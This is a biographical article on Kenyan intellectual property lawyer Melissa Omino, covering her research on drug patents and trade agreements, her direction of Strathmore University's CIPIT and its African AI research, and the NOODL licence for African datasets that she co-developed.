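# Melissa Omino: Career and Work of the Kenyan Intellectual Property Lawyer Who Directs CIPIT

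## Legal education, law practice and early research on trade and patents

Melissa Omino is a Kenyan lawyer and researcher who specialises in intellectual property (IP), the legal rights over creations such as inventions, writings and brands. She directs a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law (CIPIT). She and Chijioke Okorie developed the NOODL licence, a set of standard terms for sharing African datasets. Her earlier research covered patents on medicines and the trade agreements that strengthen those patents.

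A patent lets an inventor stop others from making or selling an invention for a limited time, normally twenty years from filing. Copyright gives authors comparable control over writings, music and software for much longer, and a trade mark reserves a brand name or logo for one business. These rights apply only in the country whose law grants them, so a company with an American patent still depends on Kenyan law for protection in Kenya. Governments whose companies own a great deal of intellectual property have therefore used trade agreements to get other countries to strengthen their legal protection.

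### Training and legal practice

Omino studied law in South Africa. She holds an LLB (the first degree in law) and a doctorate from the University of Fort Hare, and an LLM (a master's degree) from Stellenbosch University, according to *Melissa Omino*, an undated profile from Open AIR, a research network on African innovation. Open AIR calls the doctorate a PhD, but Omino, citing her thesis in a later paper, calls it an LLD (Doctor of Laws) and dates it to 2018. CIPIT's undated profile, *Dr. Melissa Omino*, describes her as a cum laude graduate without specifying which degree earned the distinction.

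According to CIPIT, Omino is an Advocate of the High Court of Kenya, a Commissioner for Oaths and a Notary Public. As an advocate, she may represent clients in the Kenyan courts. A Commissioner for Oaths takes sworn statements, such as the affidavits that courts accept as written evidence. A Notary Public certifies signatures and documents, often so that authorities abroad will accept them.

Open AIR also lists her as a partner in MJD Associates LLP, a Nairobi law firm. She may since have left the partnership, as neither CIPIT nor Creative Commons' profile *Melissa Omino*, which describes her as CIPIT's director, mentions a firm. She also co-founded IPCheckIn, a monthly meeting where patent examiners, attorneys, professors, musicians and law students volunteered to spread knowledge of IP in Kenya.

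### Evergreening and the doctoral thesis

Omino titled her thesis *Reconfiguring international pharmaceutical patent protection principles to combat linkage evergreening*, and in the subtitle she promised a solution for developing countries.

Marrs (2017) uses a broad definition of evergreening, which covers a range of strategies that patent holders use to prolong their hold on the market and keep drug prices up. Suppose a company files a patent on a drug in 2000, which lapses in 2020. In 2012 it files a second patent, lasting until 2032, on a slow-release tablet that patients take once a day instead of twice. From 2020 generic makers, which sell unbranded copies, may copy the original tablet, but they can't copy the slow-release version until 2032. If the company has moved doctors and patients to the new tablet by 2020, being able to copy the old one is worth much less. Whether this is an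 abuse depends on the new tablet, because some reformulations help patients and are expensive to test, while others do little more than extend patent protection.

Courts and legislatures can respond by setting a higher standard for the second patent. India's Supreme Court did so in 2013, when it refused Novartis a patent on a modified form of its cancer drug Glivec. CIPIT's *Access to Medicines in the Developing World* (2013), a blog post published five years before Omino finished her thesis, discussed that judgment alongside a Kenyan one. In the Patricia Asero case, people living with HIV had persuaded the High Court that an anti-counterfeiting law threatened their supply of legitimate generics. The blogger interpreted the Indian ruling as a rejection of evergreening and the Kenyan ruling as a rejection of patent linkage.

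The other term in Omino's title is linkage. A medicines regulator ordinarily checks whether a generic is safe, effective and well made, and leaves patents to the courts. Under a linkage rule, the regulator must also withhold approval while a patent on the original drug stands. This keeps the generic off the market by default, whereas the patent holder would otherwise have to sue and risk a judge finding the patent invalid. The company in the example could cite its 2012 patent to the regulator and delay even copies of the old tablet until somebody established that the later patent did not cover them. Such a rule most helps holders of weak secondary patents, because those patents are the most likely to fail in court.

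Omino and Kahumbu (2022) cite Omino's thesis for what they call the development theory of IP in *Left on Our Own*, a research paper for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. Under this theory, a society should protect IP only if it receives value equal to the rights it grants, and IP law should serve economic growth, social development and human rights. A poor country can use that test to weigh a patent rule's benefits against its burdens, as Omino and Kahumbu later did with trade agreements.

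*The impact of evergreening in the access of HIV treatment in Kenya*, a study by the health-rights organisation KELIN, identified thousands of patents among the member states of the African Regional Intellectual Property Organization, many of them extended for minor changes to existing drugs. It also found loopholes in Kenyan law that allow evergreening. The number of patents doesn't show how many generic drugs were delayed, but it suggests that the problem Omino had chosen was not only a foreign one.

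### What TRIPS requires and what it permits

Her other early field, IP clauses in trade agreements, starts from the 1995 Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which binds members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). TRIPS sets minimum standards that each member must write into its own law, including the twenty-year patent term, and principles for enforcing the rights. A member that falls short can face a case before the WTO.

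TRIPS also leaves governments some discretion, through provisions that trade lawyers call its flexibilities. The most important for medicines is the compulsory licence, by which a government lets someone make a patented product without the patent owner's consent. Under Article 31, the licensee must produce mainly for the domestic market, and the patent owner must receive adequate payment. The first condition made compulsory licences of little use to countries with no drug factories, because they had nobody at home to license and a foreign manufacturer could not make the drug under licence just to export it to them.

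Kenya was among the African countries that pressed the WTO to fix this. In 2001, with the HIV epidemic at its height, ministers adopted the Doha Declaration, which affirmed that members may use the flexibilities to protect public health and called for a solution for countries without manufacturing capacity. A temporary waiver followed in 2003 and became a permanent amendment, Article 31bis, in 2017. The amendment allows one country to license production for export to another.

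Omino and Kahumbu judge the amendment "impractical at best, and pointless at worst". They base this on two cases. The Canadian firm Apotex used the waiver to send HIV medicine to Rwanda, after a process that took years, including two of negotiation with the patent holders. No country had completed a second shipment by February 2021, when Bolivia told the WTO that it wished to buy 15 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine from another Canadian company, Biolyse Pharma. Johnson & Johnson, which held the patent, refused Biolyse a voluntary licence. Before Biolyse could get a compulsory licence, the Canadian government had to add the vaccine to a statutory list of exportable medicines, and it did not answer Biolyse's questions about the list. Bolivia still had no licence when Omino and Kahumbu wrote.

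Omino and Kahumbu took this as support for the broader waiver of COVID-19 patents that India and South Africa had requested at the WTO in 2020. They submitted the paper in March 2022, before WTO members adopted a decision on the request. They quote opponents of the waiver, namely the British delegation, which called it "an extreme measure to address an unproven problem", and the trade lawyer James Bacchus, who held that TRIPS already struck a fair balance and that many medicines would not exist without patents. They reply to the point about incentives that taxpayers had paid for most of the vaccine development. That is a good answer for COVID-19 vaccines but a weaker one for medicines that companies develop with their own money. Bolivia's failure shows convincingly that the licensing procedure did not work in an emergency. It does not settle whether patents were the main obstacle, because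 a licence would not have given Biolyse the manufacturing know-how that Johnson & Johnson had.

### TRIPS-plus and the US-Kenya agreement

In May 2021, as CIPIT's research manager, Omino published *The Proposed US-Kenya FTA and Its Impact on Kenya’s Intellectual Property Laws* with Joanna Kahumbu and two lawyers from the firm Anjarwalla & Khanna. The article describes how countries disagreed from the start about the purpose of TRIPS. Developing countries had accepted the treaty as an upper limit on intellectual property protection, hoping that richer countries would then stop pressing them individually for more. Developed countries considered it a minimum and sought further protection through bilateral agreements.

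Lawyers call the additional terms TRIPS-plus. Some lengthen patents or copyright. Another, data exclusivity, works through the medicines regulator. To approve a generic, a regulator usually relies on the original manufacturer's clinical trials. Data exclusivity forbids this for some years, so the generic maker has to repeat the trials or wait, even if no patent blocks the generic. In *Kenya-UAE deal will make some medicines very expensive*, an opinion piece on Kenya's agreement with the United Arab Emirates, Odari (2025) put the delay at five years. Odari added that a strict linkage clause makes compulsory licences ineffective. A government may license a local factory whose products its own regulator cannot approve. India, Odari noted, had refused both clauses in its 2022 agreement with the UAE.

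Omino's case was a proposed free trade agreement between Kenya and the United States. The two governments announced their plans for it in early 2020 and opened talks that July. El Harti Alonso and Agutu (2021) pointed out in *The Kenya-US Trade Negotiations* that it would have been only the second US free trade agreement with an African country, after Morocco's. The US wanted it to serve as a model for other agreements on the continent.

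INTA, the trademark owners' association, urged the American negotiators to secure standards in the proposed US-Kenya trade agreement that equalled or exceeded those in existing US agreements, though it was concerned with brands, not drugs. But the American consumer group Public Citizen, in its *Comments on Proposed U.S.-Kenya Trade Agreement* (2020), called a standard free trade agreement with Kenya "a terrible idea", partly because of the effect it would have on affordable medicines. Public Citizen coordinates the Digital Trade Alliance, in which Omino represents CIPIT.

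In the CIPIT article, Omino and her co-authors took a more conciliatory line than Public Citizen and did not tell Kenya to walk away from the talks. They argued that because Kenya imports more IP than it produces, Kenyans would mostly pay for longer protection and seldom earn from it. Longer copyright could restrict access to research and teaching material, and longer patents and data exclusivity could restrict access to medicines. They wanted Kenya to set out its interests as fully as the Americans had, consider the effect on its neighbours, and look for a middle course between two extremes. One was the collapse of talks between the United States and the Southern African Customs Union, partly over IP. The other was the 2018 Trans-Pacific agreement, which they said left IP out altogether. In fact, its signatories suspended some disputed IP provisions and kept the rest of the chapter.

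Omino was less hopeful by the time of the South Centre paper. She and Kahumbu found it contradictory that the American objectives included both respecting the Doha Declaration and seeking a standard similar to US law. They also doubted that Kenyan officials would notice the problem. The trade ministry had no internal means of examining human rights concerns, and as of 2019 it had never asked the Attorney General's office to assess a trade agreement's effect on human rights.

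All of this was prediction, because the negotiating texts were secret. Ogendi (2021), whose work Omino and Kahumbu drew on, described his own account of the likely IP chapter as speculation. Their best evidence came from the Dominican Republic, which already had a trade agreement with the United States. In December 2021 the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International asked the Dominican government to license generic versions of Paxlovid, Pfizer's COVID-19 pill. Dominican law allowed such a licence in the public interest, but the trade agreement contained a data exclusivity clause. The campaigners therefore also had to ask the government to waive the clause and the US Trade Representative to promise not to enforce it. Pfizer opposed the request, which was still pending when the paper was submitted. The case shows a TRIPS-plus term hindering the use of a flexibility that the country's own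 law provided, though it does not show that the clause would have defeated the licence in the end.

Omino and Kahumbu recommended that governments train trade officials in human rights, above all the right to health, and consult the public before adopting a final text. They wrote that negotiators should assume the TRIPS flexibilities are already hard to use and should give none of them away. Most ambitiously, they proposed that countries of the Global South (the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania) bargain through their regional blocs where the other members stand to benefit. For Kenya that meant the East African Community and the African Continental Free Trade Area. The Southern African talks suggest that a bloc can refuse American terms, but that bloc came away with no agreement. The same outcome would have been risky for Kenya, which had entered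 its own talks partly for fear of losing duty-free access to the American market under a US law due to expire in 2025.

Kenya never had to choose, because the Biden administration gave up on a free trade agreement with tariff concessions, according to Afronomicslaw, a site on African economic law. In July 2022 the two governments launched a Strategic Trade and Investment Partnership instead. The Standard's *Worker position in the Kenya-US trade agreement needs a rethink* lists agriculture, anti-corruption, digital trade and workers' rights among the partnership's subjects. Those talks reached an eighth round in September 2024. By March 2026 the governments had begun a first round of talks on a new Reciprocal Trade Framework, and IP was prominent on the agenda, according to Adams & Adams' *IP Protection Takes Centre Stage In Kenya-US Trade Talks* (2026).

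## Work at Strathmore University and the direction of CIPIT

Omino was CIPIT's research manager when she wrote about the US-Kenya trade agreement in 2021. She was also publishing on artificial intelligence (AI), a newer subject for the centre. CIPIT's work on AI has grown a good deal since, and she now directs the centre.

### The centre and Omino's posts

CIPIT is part of Strathmore University Law School, according to the news site iAfrica. Its founder, Isaac Rutenberg, is a practising IP lawyer with a doctorate in science. CIPIT describes its mission as studying IP and information technology, especially where they contribute to African law and human rights, and it recruits from political science, computer science and development as well as law. Its current staff list has Omino as director, Rutenberg as founder, three research fellows and three research assistants.

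Creative Commons lists Canada's International Development Research Centre, the Hewlett Foundation, the Ford Foundation and Open AIR among the centre's funding partners. The first three are Canadian or American, so the centre relies partly on North American money while arguing for an African view of AI.

CIPIT does not date Omino's appointment as director in her profile or its staff list. In 2023 it thanked her and her colleague Angeline Wairegi as its "management team", without giving their titles. She was director by August 2025, because CIPIT's *Ethical AI Development in Kenya* (2025) thanks her under that title, but she may have taken the post well before then. CIPIT describes mentoring researchers as part of the job.

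The centre's interest in AI predates her directorship. In November 2020, the United Nations' World Intellectual Property Organization chose a video by CIPIT's IP team as a winner in a competition to explain how AI works, one of several winning entries. Omino now oversees research at two larger ventures, which Creative Commons calls the leading Eastern African AI Policy Hub and a Data Governance Policy Centre.

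Much of CIPIT's work on data concerns privacy law. Kenya and many other African countries modelled their data protection acts on the European Union's. These acts limit how much personal data an organisation may collect and forbid reusing it for unrelated purposes. Both rules are awkward for AI developers, who need a lot of data and often train systems on data collected for other purposes. CIPIT surveyed 158 people about this, and they generally expected the rules to hinder AI innovation. The survey is weak evidence that the laws have slowed developers down, because it recorded opinions and all but seven respondents worked in Kenya. CIPIT's researchers also checked African educational platforms that use AI and serve children. Half had no public privacy policy, and only four discussed children's rights and parental consent.

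### A framework for African AI

In 2021 Omino, Wairegi and Rutenberg wrote *AI in Africa*, an early statement of the centre's approach to AI. They argued that AI would develop differently in Africa because of the continent's geography, culture and politics. They pointed to its young population, its fast-growing cities and legislation that lagged behind innovation. They also feared that unchecked AI would reproduce existing inequalities, citing research on gender bias in computer vision and racial bias in healthcare software. They wanted an assessment that did not rely on "dominant Western voices", and began by identifying who has a stake in an AI system.

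For this they used normative stakeholder theory, from business ethics, which holds that a company has duties to everyone its conduct affects, whether or not treating them well raises its profits. The theory also treats property rights as embedded in human rights, so an owner has to take account of people who own no part of the business. The development theory of IP in Omino's thesis likewise ties an owner's rights to the public benefit.

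The framework sorts stakeholders twice. The first sorting is by distance from the AI system. Primary stakeholders contribute to it directly and feel its effects directly, secondary stakeholders do both indirectly, and tertiary stakeholders are further away still. The second sorting is by the kind of claim a group can make:

| Claim | Roles |
|---|---|
| Fair economic opportunity: people can meet their needs and improve their prospects | Capitalists put money, work or equipment into a system and expect a return. Beneficiaries gain or lose economically from its use. |
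| Political equality and legitimacy: people can influence the rules, and companies obey them | Regulators make or enforce the rules. Activists are the people whose rights AI affects, and those who defend them. |
| Authenticity: people can keep up their personal and communal identities | Authenticators hold a company to the values it has declared. Advocates expect its technology to respect a community's norms. |

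Combining six roles with three distances gives eighteen categories. For an AI program that diagnoses illness and suggests prescriptions, the developers and investors are primary capitalists. A clinic that earns more by using the program is a primary beneficiary, and a pharmacy that sells more medicine as a result is a secondary one. A local community that uses the program and finds that it violates local custom can object as a primary advocate.

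Wairegi and colleagues acknowledge that the framework does not show how to correct power imbalances, settle conflicts between stakeholders or allow for their unequal influence. They would leave those matters to be worked out case by case, although a government would most need help with them. The categories are also not firm, since regulatory agencies are secondary stakeholders in the first sorting but primary regulators in the second. The framework is more useful as a checklist, because it makes a researcher look for people whom a list of developers and customers would miss. CIPIT has used it that way in its *AI Stakeholder Framework Dashboard*, an interactive chart that applies the categories to African countries' AI strategies and data protection laws to identify who is responsible for what.

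### Mapping AI applications

CIPIT's researchers also wanted to know whether African AI differs substantively from AI developed elsewhere. According to Creative Commons, the centre mapped AI applications under Omino's leadership as a first step towards an answer. The result is *Mapping of AI Applications in Africa*, an interactive dashboard with no named authors.

The map included only applications that used machine learning or deep learning, techniques by which software learns patterns from data. The developers had to be in Africa, and the company had to consist mainly of African developers making AI specifically for use in Africa. Both the application and the company had to be operating when CIPIT collected the data. These criteria would exclude an American company's translation service, even if many Kenyans used it.

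The researchers searched news articles, company websites, academic papers, reports by non-governmental organisations and other public material, and checked each candidate against these criteria. CIPIT acknowledges that they would have missed any application not mentioned in those sources. This probably favours start-ups that seek publicity over tools such as one that a hospital built for its own staff. Requiring companies to be still operating also excluded those that had failed, whose experience would have helped to explain what holds African developers back. CIPIT has since updated the dashboard and kept the earlier version online.

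CIPIT calls the dashboard a sample. In 2023 it said Africa had more than 2,400 AI organisations, but it cited no source for that figure, which is separate from the number of applications on the map. CIPIT found the most development in agriculture, health, financial technology and education. The map can show what African developers are working on, but CIPIT would need a comparable sample from another continent to show that their work differs from AI made elsewhere.

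CIPIT did attempt such a comparison for the AI workforce. In 2021 Mitchel Ondili and colleagues at the centre examined 160 companies in 21 African countries, all with at least two employees. Women made up 29% of the staff, compared with 22% in a global figure from 2018, but only 13% of chief executives and 10% of founders. The comparison with the global figure is rough because the two figures come from different years and the African one covers only companies that the researchers could find in public sources. The gap between staff and leadership is more reliable because both figures come from the same companies. Wairegi and colleagues describe how researchers applied the stakeholder framework to this problem, treating owners as primary capitalists and hiring managers as secondary ones to decide who was more responsible for the disparity.

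### The State of AI in Africa reports

CIPIT's broadest surveys of the field grew out of a conference it holds every two years. The first conference took place at Strathmore on 16 and 17 March 2023, according to CIPIT's *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview of its work. The centre published the conference's findings that May. Research fellow Valerie Kutima and five junior colleagues supplied the content of *The State of AI in Africa Report 2023* (2023), with guidance from Omino and Wairegi.

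The 2023 team found that most African countries had not yet adopted AI widely. They named eight exceptions, among them South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Togo. Togo's government was using AI to distribute social funds, and Zambia had used it to counter false information during elections. The team also recorded harmful uses, including autonomous weapons in Libya and facial recognition surveillance in Zimbabwe. Five countries, including Mauritius and Egypt, had created national AI programmes, but all the policies were so new that AI remained largely unregulated.

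The team worried most about Africa's dependence on other countries. Africans mostly used AI that foreign companies had trained on foreign data, and such systems can fail for people whom the data leaves out. African governments also tended to borrow their ethical frameworks from the richer countries that supplied the technology. The team wanted more local data, more training and frameworks that reflected African values. It said little about what those values would require of developers beyond existing principles such as transparency and accountability.

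Omino had a larger part in the next survey, CIPIT's *The State of AI in Africa Report* (2025), as principal investigator of the grant that funded it. She led a team of one research fellow, four research assistants and three interns. The report was more optimistic than the previous survey and described a "shift from consumption to creation". Its examples included Kencorpus, a collection of over 5.6 million words of text and about 177 hours of speech in Swahili, Dholuo and Luhya for training language software. It also cited AI tools that advise Kenyan farmers on pests and fertiliser, and Makerere University's models for diagnosing crop diseases in Uganda.

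These examples show that Africans are building AI, but not how far the balance has moved since 2023, because the team relied on government documents, academic work and news coverage and did not measure the same things in both years. One of its Kenyan examples even suggests a shift in the opposite direction. In 2024 Microsoft and G42, a firm from the United Arab Emirates, announced a $1 billion plan for a geothermal-powered data centre in Kenya. It may help Kenyan developers, but they would rely on foreign companies for their computing.

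The team also found that progress was uneven. Central Africa lagged behind, many regions lacked reliable electricity, and Uganda still had no dedicated AI policy. According to iAfrica's summary, the recommendations included data systems under African control, wider AI literacy, and national strategies that match African Union and global standards.

### Policy advice and public education

CIPIT has tried to bring this research to policymakers and regulators. In March 2025 it began a four-month fellowship that teaches them how AI works and how governments can oversee it. Two groups have completed it. In June 2025 the centre held its second conference, on AI governance and regulation, in Nairobi.

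The Kenyan government launched its national AI strategy in March 2025, with digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation as its main pillars. CIPIT says it played a "significant role" in developing the strategy. Omino's own role is less clear. Creative Commons reports that she sat on advisory boards for several African and global projects, including a national AI strategy process, but does not name the country. It also reports that she led the IP advisory work for an unnamed global funder of AI research in Africa. She also contributed to a study of AI in Kenya by the mobile operators' association GSMA (2024), which consulted people from universities, companies and development agencies.

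Omino co-hosts the Friendly Troll Podcast, which presents research in accessible language to listeners in the Global South. In a 2024 episode she discussed a book by Desmond Oriakhogba, an expert in IP and competition law at the University of the Western Cape. Her colleague Calvin Mulindwa presented another episode, on image rights in Kenya, in Swahili. The podcast's makers recommended the stakeholder framework and the documentary *Coded Bias* to listeners of the *AI and Human Rights* episode.

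### AI and indigenous knowledge

In 2026 Omino spoke at a Kenyan investment conference and trade fair on indigenous knowledge. She asked whether people should use AI to curate and preserve such knowledge just because they can. She and Wairegi had addressed the same subject in a 2023 chapter, *Just Because You Can Doesn't Mean You Should*.

According to CIPIT's *AI, IP and Indigenous Knowledge in Kenya*, a summary of her talk, Omino held that the issue is how people govern AI's engagement with indigenous knowledge, and that capturing data does not by itself safeguard the knowledge. A database might list a hundred medicinal plants, for example, while the community that used them stops teaching its children how to prepare them. Omino did not reject the case for using AI. Software can transcribe and organise recordings of elders far faster than a few archivists could, and some of that knowledge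 may otherwise disappear when the elders die.

Her most practical point was that a healer who agrees to be recorded has not agreed to the recording's publication, its use in training an AI model or the sale of a product based on that model. Omino wanted separate permission for each. This matters most for training, because a developer can delete a recording but cannot easily remove what a model has already learned from it. She also reminded her audience that Kenyan law restricts the use of indigenous knowledge. The Protection of Traditional Knowledge and Cultural Expressions Act of 2016 requires prior informed consent and equitable benefit sharing, which means giving something of value to the community that supplied the knowledge.

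If each new use needed separate permission, a research group would have to return to the community every time, and the people it recorded might no longer be alive. It would also have to find out who may consent to the use of knowledge that a whole community holds, since one healer's agreement may not bind the others. Because the Act is Kenyan law, a community would struggle to enforce it against a company that trains its models abroad. Omino offered the NOODL licence as one response for African language datasets.

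## The NOODL licence for African datasets, 2024 to 2026

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) came out of a copyright problem. Masakhane, a collective of African researchers who build language software, had gathered text in many African languages from the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses. The researchers then asked whether they could lawfully use this collection, known as JW300. The website's copyright notice ruled out text and data mining, and the rights belonged to a company registered in Pennsylvania. In *The NOODL license*, a talk she gave in Johannesburg in February 2025, Omino recalled having to explain to Masakhane that an American company could own text in African languages. The researchers gave up JW300 and collected new data from speakers, and then had to decide how to share it.

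### How open licences work

An open licence is a standard permission that lets anyone use a work or dataset on terms fixed in advance. Only someone who has the right to forbid that use can grant one. For a dataset, that right usually comes from copyright in the recordings or text, and sometimes from a contract or from keeping the data confidential.

The best-known open licences come from Creative Commons, an American non-profit. With CC0, an owner gives up all rights as far as the law allows, so users don't have to name the source. CC BY lets people do anything with the work, including sell it, as long as they credit the creator. CC BY-SA adds a share-alike condition, which requires anyone who publishes a modified version to license it on the same terms. Suppose a company corrects the transcripts of fifty hours of recorded Dholuo, a language of western Kenya. Under CC BY-SA, it may keep the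 corrections private, but if it publishes the corrected version, it must use the same licence. Lawyers have not settled whether a model trained on the recordings counts as a modified version.

Creative Commons also offers licences that forbid commercial use, but these apply to a start-up in Kisumu as well as to Google, because each licence sets the same terms for every user.

### The case for unequal terms

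Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, object to giving all users the same free permission. A dataset is of little use without computers, money and engineers, and users in rich countries have far more of these. A large company can therefore build a product while a Kenyan research group is still applying for funding. Tarkowski (2026), in *noodl*, a licence study for the think tank Open Future, adds that the company's product also reaches African customers first and can take the market before local developers have used the data.

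Okorie and Omino illustrate the problem with two composite stories drawn from their conversations with African data scientists, linguists and start-ups between 2019 and 2024. In one, four African women use a grant and help from colleagues in five countries to build a labelled text collection covering 20 languages. The funder puts the collection under CC0. A global technology company soon uses it to make a translation tool and charges more for the tool than local schools, start-ups and the contributors can pay.

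The story shows how the harm could happen, but it isn't evidence of how often it does, and Okorie and Omino name no real company or product. A licence also couldn't solve the whole problem, because the women can still use their own collection but lack the computing power to compete.

Okorie and Omino draw a legal principle from *Blind SA*, a 2022 judgment of South Africa's Constitutional Court. Copyright law required people to get the owner's authorisation before converting a book into a format that blind people could read. The rule was the same for everyone, but it kept blind people from books that sighted people could buy and read. The court held that the law could not treat the two groups "as if" they were "similarly situated", and that avoiding discrimination sometimes requires treating one group more favourably. Okorie and Omino apply this reasoning to datasets, whose users differ in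 their access to computing and other infrastructure.

The analogy supports the moral point better than the legal one. The court was reviewing a statute under a constitution that forbids unfair discrimination on grounds of disability. A university that publishes a dataset is not making law, and a lack of computing power is not a disability. The court also relieved the disadvantaged group of a restriction, whereas Okorie and Omino would add an obligation for the advantaged one. But a dataset's owner needs no constitutional argument to impose that obligation, because owners may generally choose their licence conditions.

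Okorie, an associate professor at the University of Pretoria, had a larger role in this work than Omino. She was principal investigator of the project that led to the licence, and she conceived the article and wrote the manuscript. Omino was co-investigator and helped refine the article. The Mozilla Foundation and Meta funded the work through Okorie's research group, the Data Science Law Lab, and the University of Pretoria also gave Okorie a grant. The licence is meant to make large technology companies, such as Meta, give something back.

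*The Esethu Framework* (2025), a paper on a later licence, credits NOODL to Okorie, Omino, Christiaan Lombard, Caroline Muchiri Wanjiru, Takudzwa Matekwe and Vukosi Marivate. Marivate is a computer scientist at Pretoria and a member of Masakhane. He and Okorie had already used case studies to examine the tension between open data and a community's control over it, in *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright* (Okorie and Marivate, 2024). Omino said in Johannesburg that Marivate had "a great influence on why the license exists".

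### What the licence requires

The team launched NOODL on 6 September 2024 in Dakar, at a workshop during the Deep Learning Indaba, a gathering of African machine learning researchers. *Nwulite Obodo* is Igbo, and Omino translates it as developing, raising or building community. In CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, Koros and Ogonjo (2025) summarise the licence section by section:

| Section | Terms |
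|---|---|
| 1. Definitions | The dataset provider grants the rights. A data recipient is a citizen and resident of a developing country who accepts the terms, though the definition can extend to others. Adapted material is anything made from the dataset by changes that need the provider's permission. |
| 2. Grant | Recipients in developing countries may use, modify and share the dataset within those countries without paying. Anyone they pass it to gets the same rights, and they may not add restrictions. The grant excludes patents and trade marks. |
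| 3. Conditions | Users keep the credits. Recipients in developing countries share adapted material under NOODL or a compatible licence, and check a recipient's location before sending it to a richer country. Users outside developing countries pay or provide a benefit to the provider before they use the data. |
| 4. Liability | The provider offers the dataset as it is, with no promise that it is accurate or suitable. |
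| 5. Termination | Users who break the terms lose their rights, but regain them if they put the breach right within 30 days. If a country stops counting as developing, its users have five years to comply before they become liable for infringement. |

Tarkowski explains that a developing country is any country that the World Bank does not class as "high-income". Creative Commons used the same definition in its Developing Nations licence, which it withdrew in 2007. ScanCode LicenseDB preserves a copy of that licence.

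Accounts of NOODL conflict on whether users in developing countries may sell what they make. Okorie and Omino write that these users may sell only outside Africa and the developing world, and "cannot sell products or outputs" to their own community. Koros and Ogonjo repeat the restriction. CIPIT's project page, *NOODL*, adds that these users must "keep data within developing nations". Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text, and writes that the licence distinguishes between users by their duty to provide benefits.

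The rule about keeping data within developing countries is compatible with any of the other readings, because it concerns the dataset and not the products. The readings do contradict each other on sales. Tarkowski is probably right about what a provider could enforce, since he is describing the legal text, while Koros and Ogonjo cite an explanatory leaflet for the sales restriction. His reading also fits the licence's purpose better. Nearly all Dholuo speakers live in Kenya and Tanzania, so a Kenyan company barred from selling there would have almost no customers for a Dholuo product.

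Omino described the terms differently again in Johannesburg. She said African developers would get the data under CC0, developers in other developing countries would get it under a Creative Commons licence, and a "multi-million dollar tech company" would have to negotiate. CIPIT reports that she similarly presented NOODL elsewhere as a "three-tiered" licence with conditions for commercial users. Her description may fairly reflect the licence's aims, but CC0 would release African users from the attribution and share-alike conditions that the licence imposes on them. A company's wealth is also not a factor in the World Bank test.

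### Three companies and one Dholuo dataset

In 2025 Maseno University, in western Kenya, became the first community to use NOODL, according to CIPIT. Lilian Wanzare led the work there. Her team held workshops in which CIPIT explained the law and the people creating a Dholuo dataset compared licences. Their representatives chose NOODL. That December, the Maseno Centre for Applied Artificial Intelligence released *DhoNam*, which contains about 51 hours of speech. Fifty-nine adults read sentences into their phones about subjects such as farming and healthcare. The Mozilla Foundation and the German development programme GIZ FAIR Forward supported the work.

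Suppose that three companies want to use DhoNam to build speech recognition. One is a start-up in Nairobi. Kenya is not a high-income country, so the start-up pays nothing, credits the contributors and puts NOODL on any modified version it shares. Tarkowski's reading of the licence allows it to sell its software to Kenyans, but Okorie and Omino's does not. Its status could be in doubt if it had registered in the United States to attract investors, as many African start-ups do, because the definition of a recipient requires citizenship and residence in a developing country.

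Before using the data, the second company, which is American, must provide whatever benefit the Maseno centre specifies. But the centre's information sheet says only that users from developed countries "are encouraged" to form partnerships, and suggests scholarships, translation software or support for local jobs, without setting an amount. A company would have to write to Maseno to learn what it owed, and might not do so if it took "encouraged" to mean that the benefit was optional.

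The third company is Chinese. Tarkowski reports that, as of April 2026, the duty to provide benefits did not apply to China, so the company, whatever its size, would get the data on the same terms as the Nairobi start-up. That could change, because the World Bank revises its income classes every July and China has been close to the high-income threshold for several years. Even if China crossed the threshold, the five-year grace period would delay any duty to provide benefits.

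All three would also have to accept terms that the centre added to the licence. They may not clone the speakers' voices or try to identify them, and they may not "re-host or re-share" the dataset. The ban on re-sharing seems to conflict with the licence's grant of a right to share, and it leaves little for the share-alike condition to apply to.

### Who has used it

Marivate, Dzingirai and colleagues (2025) announced a NOODL dataset in *Mafoko* in August 2025, four months before DhoNam came out. It brings together 25,189 glossary entries in South African languages, many of which government departments and universities had left in PDF files. Tarkowski therefore undercounted in April 2026 when describing NOODL as "a single license applied to a single dataset", meaning DhoNam. Tarkowski may have been counting only datasets whose own community chose the licence, in which case DhoNam was the first.

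Other NOODL datasets had also appeared before his report. In November 2025 the Institute of African Digital Humanities released Fulfulde stories, hymns and riddles under NOODL as *FUB-Narratives* (2025), and it followed in January 2026 with the *Spoken-Congolese-French-Dataset* (2026). Amara Hub's *DataTrust Africa* (2026) contains more than 350 clips from radio stations in northern Uganda, so far all in English. In May 2026 Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues released 3,565 Setswana tweets that three students had labelled as positive, negative or neutral, in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026).

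That makes at least six datasets, but half of them come from people close to the licence. Marivate co-wrote both the glossary and the Setswana papers, and CIPIT advised the Dholuo community. The other adopters have tended to tighten the terms. The Fulfulde texts are for research only and may not be redistributed, and Amara Hub says its clips are for non-commercial use. These organisations evidently wanted more protection than NOODL gives, or expected it to forbid more than it does.

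Many African datasets still use ordinary open licences. *AfriVoices-KE* (2026), a speech dataset in five Kenyan languages, is under CC BY. So is *Swivuriso* (2025), a South African speech dataset. Its creators wanted openness, but they acknowledged "the shortcomings of standard licenses" for African communities and named NOODL as a sign of where the field was going. Their choice suggests that researchers can sympathise with the case for NOODL and still not adopt it.

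### Objections and replies

Advocates of open data were among the first to resist NOODL, fearing that it would fence off a shared resource. At the Johannesburg talk, the moderator, Ben Cashdan, said the licence "discriminates". Omino answered that it was meant to make the playing field fair. When he asked whether a licence could distinguish between users by geography, she replied, "I mean, why can't you?" She pointed to the alarm in richer countries over DeepSeek, the Chinese AI model, and argued that companies there defended their proprietary assets while people expected data from poor countries to be free. She later told Tarkowski that communities do want to share, but that "the way open is existing right now is actually harming them".

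Tarkowski agrees that NOODL is neither closed nor proprietary, but it fails the Open Definition, a widely used standard that rules out discrimination against any person or group. Who the extra condition deters matters more than whether the licence is called open. A linguist at a small European university owes a benefit for using DhoNam, just as Google does, and may choose to study another language instead.

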